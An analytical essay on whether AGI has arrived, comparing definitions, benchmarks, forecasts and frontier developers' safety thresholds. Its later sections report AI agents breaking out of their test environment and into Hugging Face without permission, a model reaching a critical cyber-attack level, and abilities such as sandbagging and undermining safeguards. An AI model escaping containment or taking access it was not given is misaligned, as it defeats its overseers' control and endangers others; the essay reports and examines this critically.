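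METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported a time horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025). A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with the increase.

Few employers would keep someone who failed half the time. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 16 hours, and its odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. Its odds are then two to one at eight hours and four to one, or 80%, at four hours. For 99% reliability, the task would have to take a person only about ten minutes. Real curves can be steeper or flatter, but in this example a model with a horizon of two working days still fails one in five four-hour tasks, so someone would need to check its work.

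By May 2026 METR could no longer measure the best models properly. It estimated the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a 50% horizon, researchers need tasks that the model usually completes and plenty that it usually fails. For the best models, the tasks they usually fail have to be very long, and someone has to pay skilled people to spend days on each one. We therefore can't determine from the 2026 measurements whether progress has slowed or sped up, or whether a model could hold a job for a month.

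### Sequoia's "functionally AGI"

*2026*, an essay published in January 2026 by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, declares that agents can already work through long enough tasks to be "functionally AGI". The firm admits that it speaks as an investor and has no authority to propose a technical definition. Its functional definition of AGI is "the ability to figure things out".

The essay illustrates this with a company founder who asks an agent to find someone to promote a product to software engineers. The agent starts with job titles on LinkedIn, but these don't show who is good, so it looks for engaging conference talks instead. It then checks which speakers have a real following and which may be ready to leave their jobs. After 31 minutes it has one name and a draft email. A recruiter might well work like this, but the essay doesn't report whether the candidate was suitable or replied.

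Sequoia also estimates that agents could "probably work reliably for ~30 minutes". METR's January table put the best model's time horizon at more than five hours, but at a 50% success rate. The two numbers are compatible if "reliably" means a success rate much higher than 50%. Sequoia expected reliable work to reach a full day by 2028, assuming that horizons double every seven months. At the 89-day doubling time in METR's figures since 2024, half an hour would grow to a working day in about one year instead of a little over two. Both extrapolations depend on reliability improving as fast as the 50% horizon.

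Half an hour of reliable work may be very valuable to a founder, and Sequoia invests in companies that sell it. But it falls far short of the charter definition, which Todd says AI has "clearly not reached". A few months before Astra, he listed tasks that AI still did worse than almost anyone, including organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom and running a vending machine while someone tries to cheat it.

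Todd also answers a common argument that the raw intelligence for AGI already exists and only needs the right scaffolding, the kind of software a harness provides. He thinks some of the gaps are in the models' own skills. He adds that even if they weren't, building the scaffolding is a large part of the challenge, and we don't have AGI until someone has built it. This second point seems right for any definition based on work, because employers can only use systems that exist.

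Agents' Last Exam gives some support to his first point. Sun and colleagues found that changing the model affected scores about three times as much as switching between well-made harnesses. About three quarters of the failures they examined from Claude Code with Opus 4.7 came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. The agent often lacked specialised knowledge and improvised a script when a professional would have used the proper software. But Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 jumped with a better memory harness, so the relative importance of model and harness probably depends on the task. Comparisons between existing harnesses also can't rule out a much better one that nobody has thought of.

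### Ten tasks and a bet

In 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They agreed on ten tasks:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists, and answer questions about the characters' motives.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making things up.
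4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, likewise.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, likewise.
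10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

According to the AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage counted success on at least eight of the criteria as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The society also notes that Marcus cited these criteria in his reply to Huang. Marcus judged that Astra falls short.

Forrester's complaint that several of the tasks look like tests of superintelligence plainly applies to the seventh, eighth and ninth. A system can fail two of these and still pass eight tasks, but because only seven of the tasks are more ordinary, it must pass at least one of the three. That takes an achievement at the level of a major prize, which almost no person could manage.

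Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result is encouraging for the bet's fourth task, although those games are much simpler than most commercial ones. For the tenth, OpenAI says it used Astra to formalise and verify a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. However, the bet requires a system to handle "arbitrary" proofs, and this is only one. The proposed solution also came from a more capable internal model, so it can't count as a discovery by Astra. The AGI Society argues that abilities spread across several systems don't all belong to one of them. That matters for Huang's claim about Astra, but perhaps less for the charter, which refers to "systems" in the plural.

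The list is an odd measure of work because Marcus and Brundage were testing breadth and originality. A system could pass eight of the tasks and still be unable to run a payroll, and a good payroll clerk would probably fail most of them. Astra's failure to reach eight would therefore count against a broad claim of AGI, but it wouldn't show much about how many jobs Astra could do.

### What firms get out of it

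Sun and colleagues begin by observing that economic output has changed surprisingly little while AI has beaten one benchmark after another. One might expect a larger change if AI could already do most jobs better than people. Patwardhan and colleagues had already argued, however, that such figures lag behind ability. Electricity took decades to spread through the economy because firms first had to change their buildings, rules and habits. The charter definition is about what systems can do, so slow adoption doesn't refute a claim that they meet it.

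Two reports from 2026 show that AI use can rise without a matching rise in results. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

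The gap between code and releases could exist even if the code is good, because people also have to decide what to build, test it, and deal with customers. If writing code is a quarter of the work behind a release, even instant coding would raise the number of releases by only a third. Downloads also depend on demand, and faster development doesn't give users more time for apps.

Whether this counts against AGI depends on why people still do the other three quarters. If AI can't do that work well, it doesn't meet the charter definition. If it can but managers haven't let it, AI could meet the definition without this showing up in the statistics. Researchers could distinguish these cases by looking at new companies, which have no old routines or departments to protect. If AI can do the rest of the work, some of these companies should be able to release and support successful products with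 almost no staff, and researchers could count how many do.

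## Whether the disagreement is only about the word

A system can meet some definitions of AGI and fail others. Shane Legg bases his forecasts on another definition. In Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he calls a system "minimal AGI" if it can do at least the cognitive things that people can typically do. "Full AGI" would cover everything human minds have achieved, including new theories in physics and great symphonies.

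The table applies the definitions to the systems of late 2026. The blogger Zvi named GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model at the start of December (*AI #197*), though he found it less useful in many ways and mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. Most published results come from the first Astra or older models, so a "not met" in the table could be out of date.

| Definition | Threshold | Comparison group | Verdict | Reason |
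| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Some competence at a very wide range of tasks | None | Met | Users can describe almost any task and the model will attempt it |
| Chen and colleagues | Sufficient depth in many domains | Individual people | Met | Expert-level results in several fields, if behaviour is enough evidence |
| "Competent" level of *Levels of AGI* | Median skill at most cognitive tasks | Adults who have the skill | Cannot be told | There is no agreed list of tasks |
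| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100% on ten abilities | A well-educated adult | Not met | Models retain new experience only through notes, which the test excludes |
| Legg's minimal AGI | No failure at any typical cognitive task | Typical people | Not met | Systems still learn unreliably from long experience |
| Legg and Hutter | None | None | Cannot be told | Nobody can calculate the score |
| ARC Prize | Learn any human skill as efficiently as people do | People in general | Cannot be told | Astra did it for small games, but no test covers every skill |
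| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most valuable work | People who do that work | Not met | The best agent tested failed five in six freelance projects |
| Sequoia | The ability to figure things out | None | Met | Agents complete some open-ended tasks |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks | From ordinary viewers to prizewinners | Not met | Nobody has shown one system doing eight |

Current AI systems meet only the definitions of AGI that lack a comparison group or don't specify the required depth. Two people could accept every row of the table and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because they are using definitions from different rows.

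### Forbidding the word

Philosophers call an argument of this kind a verbal dispute. The standard example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. He goes round the squirrel if "go round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing its front, sides and back. Once the speakers separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

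David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. He proposes a test:

1. Forbid the word and its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, and whose truth or falsehood would settle at least part of the original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was at least partly about the facts. If there is none, it was probably only about the word.

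The test can go wrong when a language has no other words for the subject, as might happen if someone banned "good" from a language with no other moral term. English has plenty of words for memory, skill and error, so this problem doesn't arise here. Chalmers offers the test as a rule of thumb, and philosophers still disagree about what makes a dispute merely verbal. In *Merely Verbal Disputes*, Jenkins (2013) finds problems with existing accounts and proposes another.

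The post *AGI is Here* calls the latest models "minimum viable AGI", meaning just general enough to deserve the label, and suggests that GPT-5 may already have deserved it. Todd, writing about GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, says we don't have AGI yet.

Most of their disagreement disappears if neither side can use the word. The defender grants that nobody has completely solved continual learning or transfer (using what was learned in one domain in another). Todd likewise says that models can't learn from more experience than fits in their context, about a week's worth. The defender also grants that models lack full perception and robot bodies, and Todd complains that they often fail at simple web navigation. Todd adds that they are worse than almost anyone at managing a project for more than a couple of days, which the defender has little reason to contest after granting that continual learning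 isn't completely solved.

When a dispute is about what something is, Chalmers has a variant of the test that gives each party's definition its own number. Let AGI₁ be a system general enough to attempt most kinds of cognitive task, and AGI₂ one that is better than skilled people at most of them. The defender and Todd can agree that AGI₁ exists and AGI₂ doesn't. Todd almost says so when he tells readers they can call Opus 4.6 an AGI if they want to. He objects to the label mainly because he fears that people who hear AGI has arrived, and see life go on as before, will ignore warnings about much stronger systems. That is a real disagreement, but it is about how people should use the word.

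Chalmers points out that whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it, and some people in this one disagree about more than the word. Brockman thinks it is a detail whether a system's memories are in the model or in a file of notes. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Hassabis listed continual learning and memory in April 2026 among the problems that researchers still had to solve before AGI. Even if they stopped using the word "AGI", the two would probably still disagree about whether a frozen model with good notes can improve at a job over months, as a new employee does. Hassabis would lose one of his main reasons for saying that AGI hasn't arrived if it can, and Brockman would be wrong to treat where memories are stored as a detail if it can't.

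Hassabis also complains that models solve hard mathematical problems but still make basic logical mistakes. Researchers could test this kind of reliability by giving a system a hundred ordinary half-day jobs and counting how many a person had to redo. Autonomy over weeks is separate from lasting learning, because a system might finish a month-long project without being any better at the next one. To test transfer, researchers could have a system learn one firm's accounts and see whether it then learned a second firm's faster than a system starting fresh. The experiments of 2026 leave all these questions partly open, so this part of the disagreement about AGI is about facts that nobody has yet established.

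Sometimes the word itself matters. Chalmers gives the examples of laws and contracts, where deciding what counts as murder or marriage has consequences even when everyone clearly distinguishes the word's senses. The old agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI was such a case, and so is Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), Musk claimed in the lawsuit that GPT-4 and two of its successors were already a form of AGI. A judge can't decide whether a contract covers a model just by numbering the definitions of AGI.

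### A blurred border

Brockman calls AGI fuzzy, and Todd agrees that both generality and ability are matters of degree, so any line is somewhat arbitrary. The question can still have an answer, just as a two-metre man is tall even though "tall" has no sharp border. A pocket calculator is clearly not AGI, while a system that could do every job as well as the best people in it would be AGI on almost any definition.

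Vague words make some arguments pointless. Suppose two people know that a man is 178 centimetres tall but argue about whether he is "tall". Some philosophers believe that tallness begins at an exact height that nobody can discover. Chalmers points out that even if it does, the two people are arguing only about the word, because they agree about the man's height.

Height is a single scale, but Astra is far past the border on some scales and well short of it on others. Asking whether Astra is AGI is therefore more like asking whether Mongolia is a big country. Mongolia has an area of more than one and a half million square kilometres and a population of about three and a half million. Finding the exact size at which countries become big would not settle the question, because the person asking has to say whether they mean area or population. Someone who asks whether Astra is AGI likewise has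 to say which abilities they mean, and several of the answers are then quite clear.

### Moving the goalposts

Defenders of the claim that AGI is here often accuse sceptics of the "AI effect", the habit of no longer counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Altman makes a mild version of the charge in AI Magazine (2025). He thinks that if most people had seen today's ChatGPT some years ago, they would have called it AGI "for sure".

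We can check the charge against what people asked for before the systems existed. jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* quotes an early definition by Goertzel, who wanted systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, able to solve complex problems in many contexts and to learn to solve problems unknown when they were built. So critics who complain that Astra doesn't learn as people do didn't invent the requirement after ChatGPT appeared. But Goertzel's definition doesn't specify that the learning has to last, and Astra does learn unfamiliar games while playing them, so critics who insist on lasting improvement are asking for somewhat more than his definition does.

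Marcus makes the opposite accusation in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, saying that Legg moved the goalposts closer when he described AGI as better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks that humans can typically do. According to Marcus, the two had discussed the term differently in public the year before. But Legg's definition looks fairly steady across his interviews. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, his 2023 interview with Patel, he already defined AGI by the cognitive things people can typically do, and he did so again in the Google DeepMind interview. Marcus may be right about their discussion, but Legg did not invent the lower bar to suit the latest models.

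Sceptics reply that the old tests turned out to be poor proxies. People once thought that a machine would need something like general intelligence to play excellent chess. Then Deep Blue beat the world champion, although it could only play chess. It made sense to drop chess as a test because a system without general intelligence had passed it.

When a sceptic rejects a test that a machine has passed, the machine's performance on related tasks can help show whether the rejection is fair. People who pass a good test can usually do related things as well, so if the machine can't, the test was a poor proxy for machines. If the only thing wrong with the test is that a machine passed it, the sceptic has moved the goalposts. Sceptics can also commit to a test in advance, as Marcus did in his bet with Brundage.

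Legg has proposed a two-stage test with fixed rules. The system first attempts thousands of tasks for which researchers know typical human performance, and a single failure disqualifies it. If it passes, a team gets a month or two to find a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. The team may look inside the system and try whatever it likes. If the team finds nothing, Legg would call the system AGI for practical purposes.

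The rules are clear, but the bar is higher than "typical" suggests. If the first stage has 1,000 tasks and 95% of people can do each one, the average person would fail 50 of them, and hardly anyone would pass. The system has to match the combined abilities of many people. Legg could fix this by allowing as many failures as a typical person has. He might not want to, because he cares about failures that would surprise us in a person, and an AI's failures could be few but bizarre.

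### Forecasts of different things

Legg says that when one person expects AGI in three years and another expects it in twenty, they are often using different definitions. He sometimes agrees with a person about what will happen and disagrees only about what to call it.

The forecasting site Metaculus has a question about "weakly general AI" that shows how specific a definition can be. As *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* explains, it sets four tasks that a typical college-educated person could easily complete, and one system has to do them all:

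- Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver prize.
- Score at least 90% on a set of Winograd schemas. These are multiple-choice questions that take everyday knowledge, such as what "it" refers to in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big".
- Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages.
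- Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) summarises a February post by Ethan Mollick, who studies AI in business. He counted the first three tasks as met and only the game as outstanding. However, he credited the three to GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4 respectively, and the question asks for a single system. The limit on training data may be a bigger obstacle than the tasks. That data must include fewer than ten SAT exams, and a model trained on much of the internet could easily exceed this. The question could therefore stay open for years after a frontier model can do the mathematics.

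Metaculus also has a stricter question, about the first general AI system. A copy of it on the forecasting site Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, includes among its requirements a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine. The tasks must be possible for at least some humans, whereas in the less strict question they must be easy for typical humans.

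The Forecasting Research Institute gave a much stricter definition of AGI to the experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) in its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Under this definition, an AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, including judges, novelists and head teachers as well as programmers.

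| Forecaster | What has to exist | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | Median October 2032 |
| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% by 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, June 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals | Median 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, June 2026 | The same | Median 2050 |

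The institute calculated its medians on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. The expert panel gave that an 80% chance, so its answers imply roughly half that, or 40%, for AGI by 2050.

Someone could believe most of this table without contradiction. A system might pass four short tests in 2028 and take another two decades to outdo the best tenth of judges. Comparing forecasts from the same or similar forecasters gives an estimate of how much of the gap comes from definitions alone. The two Metaculus questions drew similar-sized crowds, and their medians are about four years apart. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Changing the definition seems to shift a forecast by several years. The institute's definition is more demanding than Metaculus's stricter one, which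 explains some of the remaining gap of 15 years or more, but a good part of it is probably real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

Legg's own estimate also changed while his definition stayed the same. In September, CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* said he was still comfortable with his estimate of 50% by 2028 and called it premature to say that AGI had been achieved. By the end of November he had raised the figure to 65%, according to Inc. Russia, which connects the change to a run of scientific results. The most famous was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by an Anthropic researcher and Claude, which ran to more than 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. By 27 November a mathematician at MIT had finished a series of independent technical checks, and all the main ones succeeded,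 but the institute that offers a prize for the problem had not yet recognised it as solved.

These results are odd evidence for minimal AGI, which depends on ordinary abilities such as learning a job. Almost nobody can prove a famous conjecture, so a proof is relevant to full AGI instead. The proof might still justify a higher number if it shows that AI is improving quickly in general, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the remaining ordinary weaknesses are close to being fixed.

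### Whether AGI is a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that the arrival of AGI would matter little on anyone's definition. Their essay, AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, which was unmistakable when it exploded and changed world politics at once. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A milestone has to be recognisable and has to have effects soon after someone reaches it.
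2. Nobody will be able to recognise AGI when a company builds it.
3. Even a very capable system would change the economy only over decades, as electricity did.
4. A system's power depends on what people allow it to do, and people can keep control of that however capable it becomes.
5. So an announcement of AGI gives businesses and governments no reason to act.

They support the second premise by dividing definitions into three kinds. Some are based on a system's inner workings, which are hard to observe. Others are based on benchmarks, which developers can train for without making anything useful. The definition in OpenAI's charter is of the third kind, based on a system's effects, and they think it describes the world more than the AI. For example, society won't let an AI run large medical experiments on people, so AI can't outperform medical researchers at their jobs, whatever its abilities.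 They call it a category error to ask in a laboratory whether a system outperforms people at work.

That goes too far, because being able to do a job is different from having permission to do it. A driving examiner, for example, judges whether someone can drive before the law allows them to drive alone. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that laboratory tests leave out much of what makes real jobs difficult, so a verdict based on those tests will be uncertain.

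AI has so far been slow to affect firms' results, which fits the third premise. The fourth is harder to defend after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, gaining access nobody had given them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better containment would have stopped the agents. That may be true, but then keeping control takes more than deciding not to hand over power. The incident still supports their conclusion, because it gave OpenAI urgent reasons to act that didn't depend on whether the agents were AGI.

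Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement. They say some effects might be sudden if AI systems started to improve AI without limit, and they recommend early-warning systems for this. They add that no definition of AGI captures it, since AGI could exist long before or long after recursive self-improvement. This concession is consistent with their title but hard to reconcile with their subtitle, which says that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

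### Keeping the word or replacing it

Legg still thinks the term was worth having. Without it, he says, people would have talked about "advanced AI", which also describes AlphaFold, a system that only predicts the shapes of proteins. He sees minimal AGI as an important moment in history even if, like a typical person, it doesn't transform the world.

Todd gives a more practical reason to care whether AI reaches the human level. AI with narrower abilities than ours remains a tool that makes people more productive. AI that can do almost everything we can would be more like new workers, or even a new species, and could lead to explosive growth or to humans losing control. This contrast is useful, but the change could be more gradual than it implies. A system can replace some workers long before it can replace all of them, and agents can act without permission while still bad at ordinary jobs.

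In *The term AGI is almost useless*, Toner (2026) says people mainly use the word to predict either that everything will change after a certain point or that AI still has a long way to improve. For the first use, she recommends naming the ability that would bring the change, such as fully automating AI research or adapting as well as people do, and explaining why it would.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has gone furthest in this direction. Todd lists its five stages:

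- An *automated coder* can replace an AI company's entire software engineering staff.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* can do all of its AI research.
- A *superintelligent AI researcher* is ahead of the company's best human researcher by twice as much as that person is ahead of the median one.
- A *top-human-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
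- An *artificial superintelligence* is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The first two stages are fairly easy to picture by asking what would happen if the company dismissed the people who do that work. The "twice as much" stages are less exact than they look, since they need a scale on which gaps can be compared. Chess has such a scale, so if the median professional had a rating of 2,400 and the best player 2,800, the superintelligence would need 3,600. There is no similar rating system for choosing research questions.

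Holden Karnofsky instead defines *transformative AI* by its consequences, as AI capable of changing society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Todd likes that a system could qualify by being superb at science and useless at most other jobs, but notes that the term doesn't help predict which systems will be transformative. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that effects depend on much besides the AI also applies. Fletcher and Khan report that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has tried to make the term testable. An agent passes his "economic Turing test" for a job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. By Mann's definition, transformative AI has arrived when agents can pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. This specifies what "most" means, which OpenAI's charter leaves open, but hiring someone is only a prediction that they will do the job well.

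If investors came to care about any of these other terms, companies would have the same reasons to stretch it as they have with "AGI". A narrower term is harder to stretch because outsiders can check it, for example by seeing whether a company still employs software engineers. Todd thinks AI could automate AI research before it can do most other jobs. If so, someone watching for a system that matches people at everything would notice the change too late.

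## From a verdict on AGI to a research priority

People often base advice about safety research solely on their verdict about whether AGI has arrived. Someone who thinks it has may conclude that researchers should move on to superintelligence, and someone who thinks it hasn't may conclude that there is no hurry. Each conclusion needs a further premise, which people seldom state.

### Four inferences

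| Stated premise | Missing premise | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI is here | Superintelligence is now the most pressing problem that researchers can do something about | Safety research should turn to superintelligence |
| AGI is here and no catastrophe followed | If advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, it would have done so by now | Safety research should turn to ordinary harms, such as fraud and bias |
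| AGI is not here | AI can't do severe harm before AGI, and AGI is further away than the preparations will take | There is time to prepare |
| AGI is not here | Nobody can usefully study superintelligence before AGI exists | Superintelligence is speculation, and researchers should leave it alone |

Superintelligence may well be the more pressing problem now, but the case for that depends on how fast AI is improving and how hard a superintelligence would be to control, not on whether Astra is called AGI. Current systems meet only the less demanding definitions of AGI, and by those definitions AGI may have arrived years ago. Sloan dates it to 2020. If AGI and superintelligence were consecutive stages, as people often picture them, and completing the first were a reason to turn to the second, researchers should have done so then, when the best language models still got simple arithmetic wrong.

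The argument that no catastrophe followed uses "AGI" in two senses. Current systems are AGI in the sense that they are broadly competent, while most warnings were about systems that could replace AI researchers or permanently escape human control. Todd dislikes the label because it makes these two senses easy to confuse.

Even without this ambiguity, a year without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that AGI is safe. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AGI brings a 5% chance of catastrophe each year and that it brings none. After a year without a catastrophe, their confidence in the 5% risk should fall only from 50% to about 49%.

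Safety research may be urgent even if AGI hasn't arrived, because dangerous abilities can come before AGI and AGI itself could be close. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra could break into many well-protected computer systems without a person guiding it, although nobody has shown that Astra outperforms people at most valuable work. AGI's absence today is also compatible with its arrival in two months or in thirty years. Todd is confident that AGI hasn't arrived, yet he gives about a 25% chance that AI able to automate AI research will exist before 2029.

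There is some truth in calling superintelligence speculation, since nobody can run tests on one. But researchers can already study AI systems that do parts of AI research, and AI might automate that research before it matches people at every kind of task. The inference does reflect a sound worry that early work on a distant problem is often misdirected, but that worry applies to any distant problem, whether or not it involves AGI.

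### What developers use instead of the word

Most AI companies decide when to add safeguards by testing for specific dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve developers and lists capability thresholds first among the elements they share. Only one of the policies, from the company Magic, has "AGI" in its title.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each of three areas. It covers severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

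| Area | "High" threshold | "Critical" threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
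| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024 | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, because a model that can break out of its test environment is dangerous even before release.

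OpenAI tracks an area only if it meets five conditions. The ability must be measurable and have a plausible route to harm. The harm must be severe, it must be either immediate or irreversible, and it must be something people could not have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021. A system can meet all five conditions even if it is hopeless at most human work, while doing every office job competently might not be enough to meet any of them.

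### Astra at the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. By 1 September it was sure that Astra had, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence.

Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In expert-led tests, it also built an attack that escaped from a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. Any of these abilities would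 be alarming even in a system that was bad at most other tasks.

The designation had practical consequences, though less drastic than the framework's wording suggests. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI reported that it had paused many of Astra's training and testing jobs and continued others under stricter security. It had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in, and was still holding back its largest planned run. It restarted that run on 28 August. Four days later, it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

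OpenAI thus decided itself that the model had crossed the line, what the safeguards should be, and whether they were sufficient. That is a weakness of voluntary thresholds, but outsiders can at least dispute the decision by asking which systems Astra broke into and whether the new monitoring would catch such break-ins. Huang's announcement of AGI gave them nothing comparable to check. The threshold also led OpenAI to spend substantial computing power on monitoring, roughly 20% of the amount used by the work being monitored.

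OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement is harder to apply. The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that a fivefold speed-up is too permissive, that OpenAI checks the threshold itself, and that OpenAI never defines a "generational" improvement. The post proposes stopping development when an independent body judges that METR's 50% time horizon has passed two months. This threshold would be clearer in principle, but METR already has trouble measuring horizons longer than 16 hours, so someone would first have to build a set of tasks that take skilled people months.

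### The other companies' rules

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets Critical Capability Levels for severe harms. For each type of harm, the company identifies the main ways a model could cause it, then sets the level at the minimum abilities the model would need. The levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research together with misalignment. Since April 2026 the framework has also included lower, "tracked" levels for some less severe risks. Early-warning tests are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a critical level, leaving a safety margin.

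OpenAI and Google DeepMind have different requirements for models with dangerous abilities. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for a Critical model. Google DeepMind requires adequate protection against theft for a model that crosses a level for misuse, but it requires measures against misuse only before external release. For a model that crosses a level for AI research, it requires measures against harmful behaviour before release and before high-risk internal use, but not before further development. If Google had trained Astra, the model's cyber ability alone would have been less likely to interrupt the training.

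Anthropic has moved away from fixed thresholds. Its policy originally tied each level of dangerous ability to a required set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised in July, has notes on these levels in an appendix, and its main sections cover a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. This allows for dangers that don't fit a predefined level, but makes it harder to say in advance what result would force the company to act.

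A list of thresholds can miss a danger that nobody thought to list. This is perhaps the best reason to keep some attention on general ability, since a system that can do more things can probably do more unexpected harm. OpenAI partly allows for unlisted dangers by studying a second set of abilities for which it has not yet set thresholds. These include acting over long periods without direction, undermining safeguards, and "sandbagging", which means performing differently in tests than in real use. Such abilities could make almost any other danger worse, and none of them depends on whether a system is AGI.

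Thresholds also assume that a developer can contain a model while deciding what to do with it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI added more checks to its development process. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to the public. During training, OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, so it relies more on isolation and keeps frontier models off the live internet. The decisions depend on what a model can do, how well OpenAI can monitor it and what it can access.

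### A moment or a series

OpenAI once gave AGI a much larger role in its safety planning. In its 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company said it used to view AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness".

The two views lead to different research. If AGI comes as a sudden jump, researchers can learn little from earlier systems except by practicing on them with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI says this is why it initially withheld GPT-2 in 2019. If progress is continuous, the best way to make the next system safe is to study the current one, including how people use and misuse it. OpenAI therefore releases models in steps.

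Google DeepMind's safety researchers made a similar assumption in a 2025 paper on their technical approach to AGI safety. They called it approximate continuity, meaning that general abilities won't jump far when inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Progress could still be fast under this assumption. If AI systems start doing most AI research, research effort could grow very quickly, and several gradual advances might happen within a month.

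Continuous progress also doesn't guarantee that old safeguards keep working, because a safeguard can hold while models gradually improve and then fail suddenly once they can defeat it. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi objects that there can be important changes between models, after which the previous precautions stop working or no longer fit the threat. For example, OpenAI's models had been getting better at hacking for some time, but their test environment held until July 2026, when a group of agents got out of it.

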